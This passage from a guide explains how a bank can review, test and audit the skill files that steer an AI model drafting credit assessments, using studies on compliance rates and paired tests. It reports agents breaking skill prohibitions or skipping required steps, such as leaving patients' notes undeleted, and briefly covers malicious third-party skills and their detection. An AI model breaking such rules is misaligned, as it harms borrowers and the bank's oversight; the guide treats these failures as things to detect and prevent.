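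Source: credit policy, clause 4.2
When to use: the task mentions earnings, interest or a
  coverage ratio.
Steps:
  1. Take EBIT for the year from the income statement.
  2. Divide it by interest expense for the same year.
  3. Compare the result with the policy minimum of 2.5.
Example: EBIT 6.5m, depreciation and amortisation 2.0m,
  interest expense 2.5m.
  Coverage = (6.5 + 2.0) / 2.5 = 3.4. Policy test met.
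Exception: if the loan agreement defines coverage on
  EBITDA, use that definition for the policy test.
```

The officer needs two other texts to review it. Clause 4.2 of the invented credit policy defines coverage as EBIT divided by interest expense, sets the minimum at 2.75 and allows no exceptions. The library's covenant file, covenants/missed-constraints.md, contains the rule "Use the loan agreement's definition for the covenant test only. Always run the policy test on EBIT."

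The outdated threshold is in step 3. The clause number is still correct, so the officer finds the error only by opening the clause and comparing the figures. The officer then searches the library for other copies of "2.5" and finds one in coverage.py. The search also finds the 2.5m of interest expense in the worked example, which is harmless, so replacing every 2.5 automatically would have corrupted the example.

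To check the trigger, the officer writes down several requests and marks which of them should use the pattern. "Does this borrower meet our coverage policy?" should use it, but "Has the borrower breached the coverage covenant in its loan agreement?" and "How did higher interest rates affect the company's earnings?" should not. The draft's condition matches all three, so the engineer has to narrow it in both the pattern and the index in SKILL.md, because the selector uses only the index to choose which files to load.

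For the worked example, the officer covers the answer and applies the steps to the figures. The result is 6.5 / 2.5 = 2.6, but the draft has 3.4 because it uses EBITDA. The draft's division is correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic would approve the example.

The exception looks reasonable on its own, since a bank could have such a rule. The officer finds the conflict by searching the whole library for "EBITDA" and "loan agreement" and comparing the passages. A request that covers both the policy test and the covenant test would load both files and give the model opposite instructions. Here clause 4.2 resolves the conflict. If the policy didn't address it, the credit policy department would have to decide, because an engineer who deleted one of the rules would be making credit policy.

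The corrected pattern reads:

```
Pattern: EBITDA used where bank policy requires EBIT
Source: credit policy, clause 4.2, in force from
  1 September 2026
When to use: the task asks whether a corporate borrower
  meets the bank's interest coverage policy.
Do not use for: covenant tests. For those, see
  covenants/missed-constraints.md.
Steps:
  1. Take EBIT for the year from the income statement.
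  2. Divide it by interest expense for the same year.
  3. Compare the result with the policy minimum of 2.75.
Example (invented figures): EBIT 6.5m, depreciation and
  amortisation 2.0m, interest expense 2.5m.
  Coverage = 6.5 / 2.5 = 2.6. Policy test failed.
Exceptions: none. A covenant test on EBITDA does not
  replace this test.
Checked: 14 September 2026, by hand and with the
  corrected coverage.py.
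```

The example's figures are useful because either of two mistakes would make the borrower wrongly pass. Using EBITDA would give a ratio of 3.4, and using the old minimum would make a ratio of 2.6 high enough.

### Scripts and changes between versions

A credit officer who cannot read code can still specify what a script should return. For coverage.py, the officer could give the engineer test borrowers and the expected result for each: three with ratios of 2.74, 2.75 and 2.76, one with no interest expense, and one whose accounts are in thousands. The engineer runs these cases and reads the code to check whether it contains hard-coded figures, which files and networks it can reach, and how it handles missing values. If EBIT is missing, the script should stop with an error, because if it returned zero, the model could report that as a real ratio.

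Reviewers can quickly compare a new version line by line with the last approved one. This would not have revealed the outdated threshold, because the committee changed the policy but nobody updated the file. The bank therefore also needs a list of the patterns that depend on each policy clause, so that when clause 4.2 changes, reviewers recheck every pattern that depends on it.

Comparing versions also misses old mistakes in unchanged lines. Hong and colleagues tracked 142 skill files through successive versions and found that faults rarely disappeared once present. A bank that reviews only the changes would probably keep whatever its first review missed, so it should also reread the whole library periodically.

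Some edits make earlier checks invalid. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares skill texts with records of what agents did with them and derives 17 authoring practices. One is to state which results need rechecking after which changes. If the minimum in the coverage pattern changes, for example, the outcome of the worked example also needs rechecking.

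### Review questions drawn from 307 failures

A reviewer also needs to know which defects tend to cause wrong answers. In August 2026, Dong and colleagues studied this by running the same task with different skills or with none, with the model, harness and data fixed. They counted a functional failure when the run with the skill failed and a comparison run passed. They counted an efficiency regression when both runs passed but the run with the skill used more tokens and more time, and at least one of the two more than doubled. After removing ambiguous and duplicate cases, they had 125 functional failures and 182 efficiency regressions. The review questions in the table are inferences from their categories.

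| Cause | Cases | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional failures** | **125** | |
| Required element done wrongly | 46 | Does any formula, unit, default or example differ from what the task requires? |
| Required element left out | 36 | Does an example or checklist omit something the policy requires? |
| Too much procedure to finish the task | 4 | Can the model complete these steps within its limits? |
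| Output in the wrong place | 24 | Does the file prescribe a location or layout that could conflict with the request? |
| Mismatch with the software environment | 13 | Do the scripts need software or versions that the bank's system lacks? |
| Skill used for an unsuitable task | 2 | Does the file list the requests it should not handle? |
| **Efficiency regressions** | **182** | |
| Excessive procedure | 114 | Does every case need every step? |
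| Too much text in the context | 46 | Can background material move to a reference file? |
| Fragile or incompatible software | 22 | Does the task really need this package? |

In most of the functional failures, the skill was on the right subject but wrong in a detail. One task was to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the model calculated a plain ratio, so its values were 100 times too small. In another task, the skill's example showed only some of the settings that a program had to offer, and the model left out a required setting that wasn't in the example. Similarly, a credit pattern that lists three of four covenant tests could lead a model to omit the fourth.

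The counts do not measure how often skills do harm, because the model succeeded without any skill in only 38 of the 125 functional failures. In the other 87, it succeeded with a different skill, which does not prove that it would have done better with none. All the runs used Claude Opus 4.6 in one harness, and most of the tasks came from software engineering.

The two cases of unsuitable use probably understate the risk at the bank from triggers that fire too widely. In the experiment, the agent could leave an irrelevant skill unopened, but the bank's harness injects whatever the selector picks.

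Excessive verification accounted for 67 of the 182 efficiency regressions. This is in tension with common authoring advice, since Hong and colleagues count a missing validation step as a fault and found it in 69% of files. A reasonable compromise is to ask for one check aimed at the known mistake, such as confirming that the earnings figure matches the EBIT line, and to delete general instructions to verify everything.

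A reviewer can also start from the task, list the operations it requires and look for each one in the files. Cheng and colleagues label the support for each operation as full, partial, absent or conflicting. For the policy coverage test, the operations are finding EBIT, finding interest expense, dividing EBIT by interest expense, and comparing the result with 2.75. The defective draft conflicts with the comparison step.

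When the researchers used these labels to choose among public skills, the success rate of the first choice rose by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. That is only three or four more successful runs out of 69 for each combination of model and harness, and the idea came from observations on the same tasks. The labels are a sensible checklist, but these results are weak evidence that using them leads to better choices of skills.

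### A date and a check for each claim

The last line of the corrected pattern follows a practice from a finance library. In *FIN-RSI*, Ye, He and colleagues (November 2026) published 131 skill documents on financial data and tools, dating each claim and recording how they verified it. The documents cover facts that can go out of date without warning, such as a data tool's default settings or licence terms. Six rules each have a separate card that gives the rule, its source and the automatic checks for it.

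One card concerns stock splits. When Amazon split each share into 20 in June 2022, the quoted price fell by 95%, although shareholders lost nothing. A trading program that reads the raw prices treats this as a collapse and bets on further falls, without producing an error message. The check runs the program on both raw and split-adjusted prices and rejects it if its trading positions differ.

Ye and colleagues also tested their checks by planting each type of error in a program and confirming that the check caught it. The bank could test its human reviewers similarly, by adding a file like the defective draft above to a batch and counting how many of the four defects they find. A reviewer who finds only two has probably missed real defects in other files. The bank must make sure that the planted file never reaches the live library.

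The experiments did not test whether dated claims lead to better answers, but they do suggest when a pattern should rely on code. With a list of the library's functions, 20 small and medium-sized models produced valid trading programs in 16.1% of attempts. Adding a one-line description of each rule left the figure at 16.1%, but naming the correct, already tested function raised it to 29.7%. For an exact calculation such as the coverage ratio, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the pattern could direct the model to run coverage.py.

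### Skills from outside the firm

The bank may also want to use a skill that a vendor or stranger has published, such as one that extracts tables from annual reports. Such a skill needs more review than an internal one, because the bank has no build records for it and its author may be careless or hostile. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108 in seven public registries, or about 0.4%.

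The engineer should record who published the skill, where the bank got it, its licence and its exact version, and keep a copy inside the bank so that the publisher cannot change the skill unnoticed. Scanning software can help the engineer decide which skills need a closer look. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's text before anyone uses the skill and sends high-scoring skills to a person. It is designed to catch attacks in the text, so the code in bundled scripts must be analysed separately for harmful behaviour hidden only there. The engineer should still read skills that score low.

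Restricting a skill's permissions limits the damage from anything the review misses. A skill that extracts tables only needs to read one document and return its contents, so the harness should block it from accessing the network, accessing customer databases or sending messages.

An outside skill also cannot cite the bank's own policy. If its procedure involves a credit rule, the credit officer should rewrite it as an internal pattern with a clause number and an owner.

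### How well reading predicts a skill's effect

A reviewer may not be able to tell from reading two drafts which will work better. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of skill texts, each pair written for the same model and type of task, and asked which text would produce better performance. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, about as often as a coin toss. When the texts' effects differed by at least five points, it usually picked the worse one, choosing correctly only 15.8% of the time.

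Three criteria raised the overall figure to 73.8%:

- The text explains why the model fails.
- Its steps are specific enough to carry out.
- It forbids particular harmful actions.

Huang and colleagues derived these criteria from pairs in the same experiment, which probably makes the result look better than it should. However, when they gave the criteria to the models that write skills, results improved in all nine combinations of model and task type, by 1.55 points on average. A more conventional checklist, with items such as clarity, completeness and tone, lowered results by 0.59 points. The bank's review form should therefore give more space to the three criteria than to style.

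Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, are more optimistic about reading. They use a language model's internal values as it processes a document to score properties such as technical detail, clear inputs and outputs, and coverage of failures. Five of these scores each correlated at about 0.78 with the change in success rate (1 would be a perfect match). The correlations are nearly identical, which suggests that the scores reflect overall quality more than five separate properties. The comparison also included skills deliberately made to lack one of these qualities, and telling those from sound skills is easier than choosing between two plausible drafts. The method may therefore be good at catching poor drafts but unable to rank decent ones.

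Neither study tested human readers. A credit officer knows the bank's policy and may do better than GPT-5.4, but no result here shows it.

Even an expert who reads only the text of a skill file cannot always give one verdict that is right for every model. Cheng and colleagues gave the same skills to three models in three harnesses, and on 32 of 87 tasks the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. In one scheduling task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills in the same harness.

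Test records are a better guide to a skill's value than reading its file. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) reports that in 12 of 15 settings, past runs with and without a skill provided a better ranking of its benefits than past runs with the skill alone.

### The time a review takes

Yim and colleagues' method produces between 10 and 30 files per library, and the example file they describe contains six patterns. A library of 20 such files has 120 patterns. At ten minutes per pattern, one complete reading takes 20 hours. If the credit officer and the compliance officer both read everything and the validator samples a quarter, the total is 45 hours, not including the engineer's review of the scripts.

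Twenty hours is also too long to read attentively in one stretch, and a tired reader is more likely to accept a familiar-looking line such as "the policy minimum of 2.5". At two hours a day, the reading takes two working weeks. A model that drafts new patterns in minutes can produce them faster than the officers can read them, so the bank should limit how many enter a single review.

Conflicts between files are harder still to find. With 120 patterns there are 7,140 pairs, and comparing them all at one minute per pair would take 119 hours. The bank can reduce this by comparing only patterns that share a defined term, such as EBITDA, or that the selector can load together. A language model can also list possible contradictions for a person to judge, though an empty list would not prove that there are none.

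The bank can save the most time by deciding which patterns need two full readings. Both the credit officer and the compliance officer should read a pattern that can turn a failed policy test into a pass, but only the credit officer needs to read one that sets the order of headings in the assessment. If 40 of the 120 patterns can affect a credit decision, and the compliance officer reads only those, that officer's reading time falls from 20 hours to under seven. The compliance officer should choose the patterns, because the author of a pattern may not realise that it affects a refusal.

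## Testing whether the model follows the skills and whether they help

The credit officer's signature on the corrected coverage pattern settles what the model ought to do. To find out what it actually does, the validator has to run it and ask four separate questions about each run:

- Did the selector load the right file?
- Did the model carry out the steps?
- Did the model respect the prohibitions?
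- Was the answer better than the one the model gives without the skills?

A run can do well on one question and badly on another. If the selector loads the wrong file, the model may still report the correct ratio of 2.25 because it happens to use EBIT anyway. The model may also follow every step and get the wrong ratio because it took EBIT from last year's accounts. A validator who records only whether the answer is right would miss the selector's fault in the first run and might blame the pattern for the error in the second.

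### How closely models follow a skill

The SKILL-USE benchmark, which Han and colleagues published in August 2026, scores opening a skill, following its steps and respecting its prohibitions separately. Its 177 tasks draw on 79 publicly available skills, and each task has a marking scheme that the model cannot see. The score for a run is:

SU = *g* × (0.7*C* + 0.3*B*)

Here *g* is 1 if the model opened the skill and 0 if it did not. *C*, for compliance, is the weighted share of the prescribed steps the model carried out. *B*, for boundary, is the weighted share of the prohibitions it respected. A model that opened the skill, completed 60% of the steps and respected 70% of the prohibitions would score 0.42 + 0.21 = 0.63.

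The best average score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. Failure to open the file explains only part of the shortfall, because even in runs that opened it, no combination of model and harness scored above 0.638 for compliance or 0.724 for boundary. Even the best models missed more than a third of the steps and broke more than a quarter of the prohibitions, by weight. These rates are for difficult requirements, since Han and colleagues dropped any that a strong model met without the skill and designed tasks in which the forbidden shortcut was tempting.

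Models obeyed prohibitions more reliably than they completed steps for nearly every type of skill. The exception was security and compliance skills, where they completed the steps reasonably well but broke the prohibitions more often. A bank's skill files probably resemble these more than the other types.

The rankings also changed with the harness. In Codex, GPT-5.5 fell to third, behind two Claude models, and its compliance after opening the skill dropped from 0.625 to 0.490. A bank therefore has to test the model in the harness the bank uses.

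Following a skill badly may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that used a skill with runs of the same model on the same task without one. Runs that scored below about 0.5 for following the skill completed less of the task than the runs without skills, and runs that scored higher completed more. They suggest that a model that starts a prescribed method and abandons it halfway does worse than if it had used its own approach. This is plausible but not proven, because a run that went wrong for another reason, such as running out of time, would score badly on both following the skill and completing the task.

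*OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in office tasks such as writing reports and making slides. Agents opened the provided skill in about 48% of cases. Explicitly telling them to use it raised the figure to 94%, but they still skipped some steps and did the opposite of others. Many popular skills also didn't improve the work. Three of four skills for making posters led to lower average scores than using no skill.

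### Rules that depend on other rules

Many lines in a skill file limit or modify other lines, and a model can follow one line while breaking another that limits or modifies it. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such relations in 86 software tasks. In one case, a skill required the agent to delete patients' notes after processing them. The agent finished the visible work but left the notes on the disk.

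The table gives an invented credit rule for each relation, with the range of failure rates across six models.

| Relation | Example in a credit file | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Confirm that the accounts are audited before calculating coverage | 38–86% |
| Constraint | Use figures from the latest full year only | 9–80% |
| Follow-up duty | After the draft, list every figure that staff must confirm | 36–57% |
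| Exception | For a covenant test, use the loan agreement's definition | 33–57% |
| Joint duties | Run both the policy test and the covenant test | 0–50% |
| Conflict | If two patterns give different minimums, stop and ask | 50–67% |
| Override | A failed policy test outweighs a strong overall rating | 25–100% |
| Fallback | If the accounts do not state EBIT, calculate it from profit before tax | 0–18% |

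Overall, between 35% and 70% of runs ended in an unsafe result. The rates for joint duties, conflicts and overrides are each based on only a few cases. Chen and colleagues also chose high-impact relations and wrote requests that could lead an agent to take a shortcut, and they warn against reading the figures as failure rates in ordinary use.

Their most useful result for a bank is that agents sometimes went wrong even when the text was clear to human readers. Three people read 12 of the cases in which agents had gone wrong. A majority agreed on the safe action in every case, and they judged none ambiguous. So a credit officer who finds a rule clear still has no assurance that the model will follow it.

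When the researchers rewrote the 12 skills to make the governing conditions more prominent, violations fell from 11 to 5. In another trial, with 11 cases, they asked the agent to list the relevant conditions before starting and check them before finishing, and violations fell from 11 to 4. Both trials used cases selected because the agent had failed them, so it might have done better on a second attempt even without these changes.

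### Gains that disappear in a fair comparison

A model may ignore a skill even when the skill's full text is in its context, and a careless comparison can still make the skill look useful. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models coding and mathematics problems twice, once with a searchable skill library and once without. Each search added the full text of the three best matches to the model's context.

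On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 14.2 points higher on the problems for which it retrieved skills than on the rest. But it scored 39.4 points lower on those problems than it did without the skill library. The first comparison was misleading because the model chose when to search, so the two groups differed in difficulty. The bank would make the same mistake by comparing drafts for which the selector loaded the coverage pattern with drafts for which it did not.

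Cho and Park also had GPT-5.5 examine 85 cases that two of the models got right without skills and wrong after retrieving them. Most often, the final answer showed no sign of the retrieved text. The two models' scores fell by 15.9 and 17.9 points with the real skills, and by 10.2 and 5.0 points when meaningless filler replaced them. So some of the drop seems to come from the search or the extra text, not from bad advice. The problems were short and had nothing to do with credit, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to what the bank would see.

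### Which results apply when a selector injects the files

The invented bank injects its skill files, so the 48% opening rate that Han and colleagues found is irrelevant to it. Their finding that models in Claude Code more often used no skill once the library grew from one skill to ten is irrelevant for the same reason.

The results on following a skill do apply. Han and colleagues ran the same tasks in Codex with progressive disclosure and with injection. Injection made models much more likely to use the skill, especially models that had seldom opened it. But among runs that used the skill with both methods, scores hardly differed. Injection therefore fixes the failure to open a skill file, but models can still fail to follow what it says.

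SLBench's failure rates are relevant too, because Han and colleagues note that it loads the whole skill in advance. Cho and Park's finding about ignored text also applies, since their models were given the full text.

### Hard rules in code

Given this evidence, the best approach is to stop relying on the model for any rule that must always hold. For example, the customer-support skill that Bako and colleagues described in October 2026 uses a script to check quotations. All 1,769 quotations from the 132 test cases passed, including the about 0.3% that differed from the source only in apostrophe style, which the script allows.

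The script guarantees that result whatever the model does, because it rejects any draft with an altered quotation. The researchers did not log how often this happened, so the 100% does not measure how well the model follows an instruction to quote exactly. A bank that wants to measure this should log each rejection.

Some procedures can be converted almost entirely into code. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate skill files into programs that enforce the order of the steps and call the model only where a step needs judgement. Across 11 skills for compliance work, models that read the ordinary text met between 26% and 54% of the requirements on average, while the translated versions met between 96% and 100%. Automatically optimising the wording achieved far less. For GPT-4o, it raised adherence only from 32.6% to 37.2%.

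The translated programs still rely on the model in places. The best translator built 84% of the mandatory requirements into the program's structure and left the rest as instructions, and one translator omitted 2.5% of the mandatory requirements. A program can force the model to classify a document before sending it, but cannot ensure that the classification is correct. The adherence results may have favoured the programs because GPT-5, which judged adherence, could see the program's structure as well as the record of the run.

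For the coverage rule, the harness can run coverage.py before the model starts drafting and reject any draft whose ratio or verdict differs from the script's. The model then only has to find the right EBIT and interest figures, and the bank can concentrate its testing on that step. The written pattern is still useful as a specification that a credit officer can read, but the engineer now has to keep it consistent with the code.

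### A paired test on 400 past assessments

The bank runs the same cases with and without the skill library to measure whether it improves the results. In a hypothetical test of 400 past assessments, the model gets 300 right without the skills and 320 right with them.

| | Right without skills | Wrong without skills |
|---|---|---|
| Right with skills | 286 | 34 fixed |
| Wrong with skills | 14 broken | 66 |

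Only the 48 cases whose result changed provide evidence about the difference between the two runs. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that, in the same kind of test, cases on which both runs agree carry no information about a difference.

Suppose that the skills make no difference overall. Each changed case is then as likely to be broken as fixed, like the toss of a coin. Over many such tests, the number fixed minus the number broken would average zero, with a standard deviation of √48, or about 6.9. The observed difference is 20, so:

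*z* = (34 − 14) / √(34 + 14) = 20 / √48 ≈ 2.9

By McNemar's test, which compares paired results, chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, in about 0.4% of tests. If the validator treated the two runs as separate samples, *z* would be only 1.7 and the gain could be mistaken for chance.

The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities gives about 0.6%. The difference does not matter here, but it can near a threshold. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the approximate probability was 0.049 and the exact one 0.054, on opposite sides of the usual 5% limit. The bank should use the exact calculation, which any statistics package provides.

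It should also report the likely size of the gain. In this test the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points, so the library probably helps, but the improvement could be small.

The number of cases limits what the test can detect. If *d* is the share of cases whose result changes and *n* is the number of cases, the smallest lead that reaches the 5% threshold is about 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*). *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) applies this formula to a test in which about a quarter of the results changed. The smallest detectable lead was 9.4 points with 108 questions, 5.5 with 322 and 2.2 with 1,985. At the bank, 12% of the results changed, which gives 3.4 points for 400 cases and 6.8 for 100. A true gain of exactly that size would miss the threshold about half the time, so the bank needs more cases than the formula implies.

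When a test turns out to be too small, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends that the tester add cases, widen the permitted margin and state which margin applied, or report the difference and its interval without calling the system certified.

The result can look more certain than it is for two reasons. First, a language model may answer the same question differently on another run, so some of the 48 changes may have nothing to do with the skills. The bank can estimate how many by running the cases twice without skills and counting the changes. Second, several assessments of one borrower are not independent, because the same oddity in the accounts can make all of them go wrong. The validator can avoid this by using one assessment per borrower.

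### The 14 broken cases

A gain of 20 correct answers does not excuse 14 new errors until somebody has read them. In the invented test, the validator and a credit officer find these causes:

| Cause | Cases | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The selector loaded the coverage pattern for a covenant test | 5 | Narrow the description in the index |
| The pattern did not suit the borrower's accounts | 4 | The credit officer revises the pattern |
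| The model skipped or misapplied a correct step | 3 | Move the step into a script, or reword it and test again |
| The approved answer was itself wrong | 2 | Correct the answer and mark both runs again |

Whether an error wrongly passes or wrongly fails a test matters as much as its cause. If six of the 14 errors turned a failed coverage test into a pass, and most of the 34 repairs only corrected rounding, the bank has gained small improvements but taken on the risk of bad loans. The validator should therefore count wrong passes separately, so that repairs elsewhere don't offset them.

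The officer also has to check the approved answers in the 34 fixed cases. Correcting only the answers that count against the skills would bias the result in the skills' favour.

Once someone has used these 14 cases to improve the files, the 400 assessments are no longer an independent test of the library. ASDA's acceptance threshold has the same weakness. The revised library needs to be tested on new cases.

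### What zero breaches can establish

The coverage pattern forbids the model to use EBITDA in the policy test. Suppose the validator runs 300 independent cases and finds no breach. If the true breach rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test cannot rule out a rate near 1%. At that rate, a bank that drafts 5,000 assessments a year would have about 50 breaches.

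At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so the bank would need about 3,000 clean cases to lower it to 0.1%.

Each case also has to give the model an opportunity to break the rule. If the rule is about EBITDA, a borrower's accounts that never mention it test very little. Ten rewordings of one borrower's file also do not make ten independent cases. For most banks, enforcing a serious prohibition in code is cheaper than collecting enough cases to trust the model to obey it.

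### Testing the selector and the separate files

The validator can test the selector without looking at final answers. A credit officer writes a list of requests and marks which files each one needs, and software counts the files the selector missed and the ones it loaded unnecessarily. The list should include some requests that need no file. Han and colleagues tested models on 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but did not call for the skill, and found that the models best at following skills were often the worst at ignoring skills they did not need.

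A model's errors in choosing files may barely show in its answers. In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) replaced precise conditions for using each skill with vague labels. Conflicts over which skill to use rose from 3 to 30 out of 32 tasks, but the number of correct results fell by only about one. In another test, Kang added a second skill that covered the same work in different words. Rewording a request without changing its meaning then changed which file the model chose first in 8 of 16 pairs. When the second skill was unrelated, rewording changed the first choice in none of the pairs. The samples are small, but the bank can easily copy the method by writing each request in two or three ways.

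To see what one skill file contributes, the validator removes it and reruns the cases for which the selector would have loaded it. Bako and colleagues did the same with parts of the index that their skill searches. The largest loss came from removing the pages that gather a procedure from several articles, which cut successes from 110 to 101 out of 132 cases. Fifteen cases got worse and six got better. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so they were right to treat the result as only suggestive.

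A bank that removes 20 skill files one at a time and tests each removal at the 5% significance level should expect about one file to look important by chance, even if none affects the results. Removing a file that matters may also change nothing if another file contains the same rule. The validator can check for this by removing both.

The last of these tests changes details that should not matter. The validator renames the company, reorders the documents or relabels the accounts from pounds to euros without changing the figures, and the coverage ratio should stay at 2.25. If it changes, the validator should repeat the original case to rule out ordinary variation between runs before concluding that the model is responding to something outside the credit policy.

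### Recent cases and the automated judge

The bank should set aside the latest few months of assessments for testing before anyone builds or tunes the library. Borrowers' older published accounts may have been in the base model's training data, and old assessments may not resemble current business. Approved answers from before September 2026 also need updating to the new minimum of 2.75.

Code can check a ratio, but the bank may want a language model to judge whether a written explanation is adequate. Such a judge introduces error: Bako and colleagues found that single judgements of the same output disagreed about 15% of the time. They took the majority of three judgements and estimated that this still left the overall rates uncertain by two or three points, about half of the five-point gain in the bank's test. They also failed to record the exact version of the judge model and could not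 recover it later.

Han and colleagues had their judge score 83 runs three times each. The score for a single run typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages over many tasks varied much less, so the bank should not accept or reject a pattern based on one scored run.

The marking rule can change the result as much as the judge does. In a check of 16 runs, Chen and colleagues found six with evidence of both safe and unsafe behaviour, such as a report that mentioned the right rule after the agent had already broken it. They counted these as unsafe, which gave an unsafe rate of 37.5%. Counting any run with safe evidence as safe would have halved the rate. The stricter rule is better for a bank, which should write down its marking rule before the test.

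Credit officers should mark a sample of the same answers without knowing which ones the model wrote with skills. If they disagree with the judge more often about one group than the other, the paired test is biased.

### Results for different groups of customers

An average gain can hide harm to some customers. In the invented test, the 400 borrowers include 80 small companies:

| Borrowers | Cases | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
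|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 320 | 30 | 6 | +7.5 points |
| Small companies | 80 | 4 | 8 | −5.0 points |

With only 12 changed cases, the result for small companies could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is much less likely to be, since chance alone would produce one this large in fewer than 1% of tests. One likely cause is that small companies often publish shortened accounts with no line for EBIT. The bank should test the library on more small companies before using it for them.

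US law also forbids lenders to discriminate by characteristics such as race, sex and age. For personal loans, or loans to small firms that depend on one owner, the validator can change the applicant's name or other details that suggest such a characteristic while keeping the finances the same. Any consistent change in the assessment needs an explanation. This test works even if the bank holds no data on its customers' ethnicity, but it cannot detect a rule that applies to everyone equally but harms one group, such as a preference for certain postcodes. The bank has to compare error rates and outcomes across real groups to look for such rules.

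### A validation test plan

The validator should decide on the test cases, measures and approval conditions before seeing any results. The figures below are invented for the credit-assessment library, and another use would need different ones.

| Test | Cases | Measure | Condition for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 200 requests in varied wording, 50 of which need no file | Files missed and files loaded needlessly | No policy test runs without the coverage pattern |
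| Steps | 60 runs marked by a credit officer | Share completed, reported for each step | No step that affects the verdict falls below 95%; otherwise it moves into code |
| Prohibitions | 300 borrowers whose accounts make a breach possible | Number of breaches | None, and code enforces any rule for which a 1% breach rate is unacceptable |
| Result | 400 recent borrowers, with and without skills | Cases fixed and broken, with an interval for the gain | The whole interval is above zero, and someone has explained every wrong pass |
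| Single files | The cases that load each file | Changes when the file is absent | The owner justifies or deletes any file with no visible benefit |
| Irrelevant details | 50 borrowers, four altered versions of each | Verdicts that change | None beyond the variation between identical runs |
| Customer groups | At least 100 borrowers in each group | Cases fixed and broken in each group | No group is worse off by more than a margin that compliance staff have set |
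| Automated judge | 100 answers that officers also mark | Disagreements, with and without skills | No sign that the judge favours either set of answers |

The selector test should come first, because a faulty selector would spoil most of the other tests. The main comparison takes the most work. If the bank runs each of the 400 cases three times with the skills and three times without them, it needs 2,400 runs. The officers' marking will probably cost more than the computing, and the bank has to repeat the tests on any new base model, so it should write the marking scheme carefully enough to reuse.

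## Recording, monitoring and rolling back the library in use

Suppose the library passes its tests and goes into use in the autumn of 2026. In June 2027 an internal auditor asks the bank to explain a credit assessment dated 12 October 2026. The borrower had EBIT of 9.0m and interest expense of 4.0m. Its coverage of 2.25 was below the 2.75 minimum, and the bank refused the loan. Since then, the credit department has edited the coverage pattern twice, the engineers have updated the harness, and the vendor has withdrawn the model, so the bank can explain the assessment only from what it stored in October.

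### The decision record

A decision record contains the data that show which model, skill files and inputs produced an output. For this invented assessment it could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run 0417, second attempt; the first timed out | Whether the bank discarded an earlier draft |
| Base model | Identifier requested, identifier the vendor returned, date, time and settings sent | Which model answered, as far as the vendor discloses it |
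| Harness | Version 4.2, with the version of the output checks | Which software built the prompt |
| Selector | Its version, the index it read, and its choice: ratios/wrong-definition.md | Whether it chose the right file |
| Skill files | Release of 14 September 2026, with the hash of each loaded file | The exact text the model received |
| Inputs | The full prompt, including the analyst's request, and a copy of the accounts | Whether the figures came from the right year |
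| Tool results | coverage.py 1.3 received 9.0m and 4.0m and returned 2.25, failed | How the system reached the ratio |
| Output | The complete draft before anyone edited it, and the result of each check | What the model wrote |
| Human action | The analyst's edits; the credit officer's name, decision, reason and time | Who refused the loan, and why |

The bank keeps each record for at least the retention period that applies to the credit file.

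Small gaps can make such a record misleading. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 stored runs of models on invented compliance and data-quality cases. For the Claude models, the logs showed a temperature of zero, but the software had never sent that setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the logs do not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The bank should therefore store the settings it sent, and keep the model's raw answer next to the decision the software recorded.

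The record needs to include the whole prompt because one sentence can change the result. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, asked models to judge whether their forecasts of simulated investment returns would beat the historical average. Claude Opus 5.5 answered yes in 32% of cases when the prompt added that such forecasting was very unlikely to work, and in 61% of the same cases when it added that earlier research had found a real signal. An analyst who types "this is a strong client" may influence a credit draft in a similar way, so the auditor needs to see that remark.

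A record can also look complete when entries are missing. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. A format check accepted every damaged record, but comparing the records with a separate log kept by the software that ran the tools exposed every deletion. The bank can make the same comparison by having coverage.py write its own log, ideally on a different system, since one fault could affect two logs in the same place.

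### Hashes and signed releases

The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters for each file. Nobody can feasibly write a different file with the same hash, so if the bank kept only the hash of October's pattern, it could still confirm that a file was the right one. It could not recreate a lost file, because the hash does not contain the text, so it also needs an archive of every version.

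A signed release ties the hashes to an approval. The engineer lists every file in the library with its hash, and each approver signs the list with a private key, a number that only that person holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed and that the list has not changed since. The signature does not show how carefully the signer read the files.

The same tools can protect decision records. *NovaFabric*, a system that Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) designed for AI agents, signs the record of each run, adds a timestamp from an outside service and enters the record in an append-only log, where nobody can alter an old entry undetected. It detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. However, a person who controls the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. The team that runs the library should therefore not control the key for its decision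 records.

### The approved file and the file that ran

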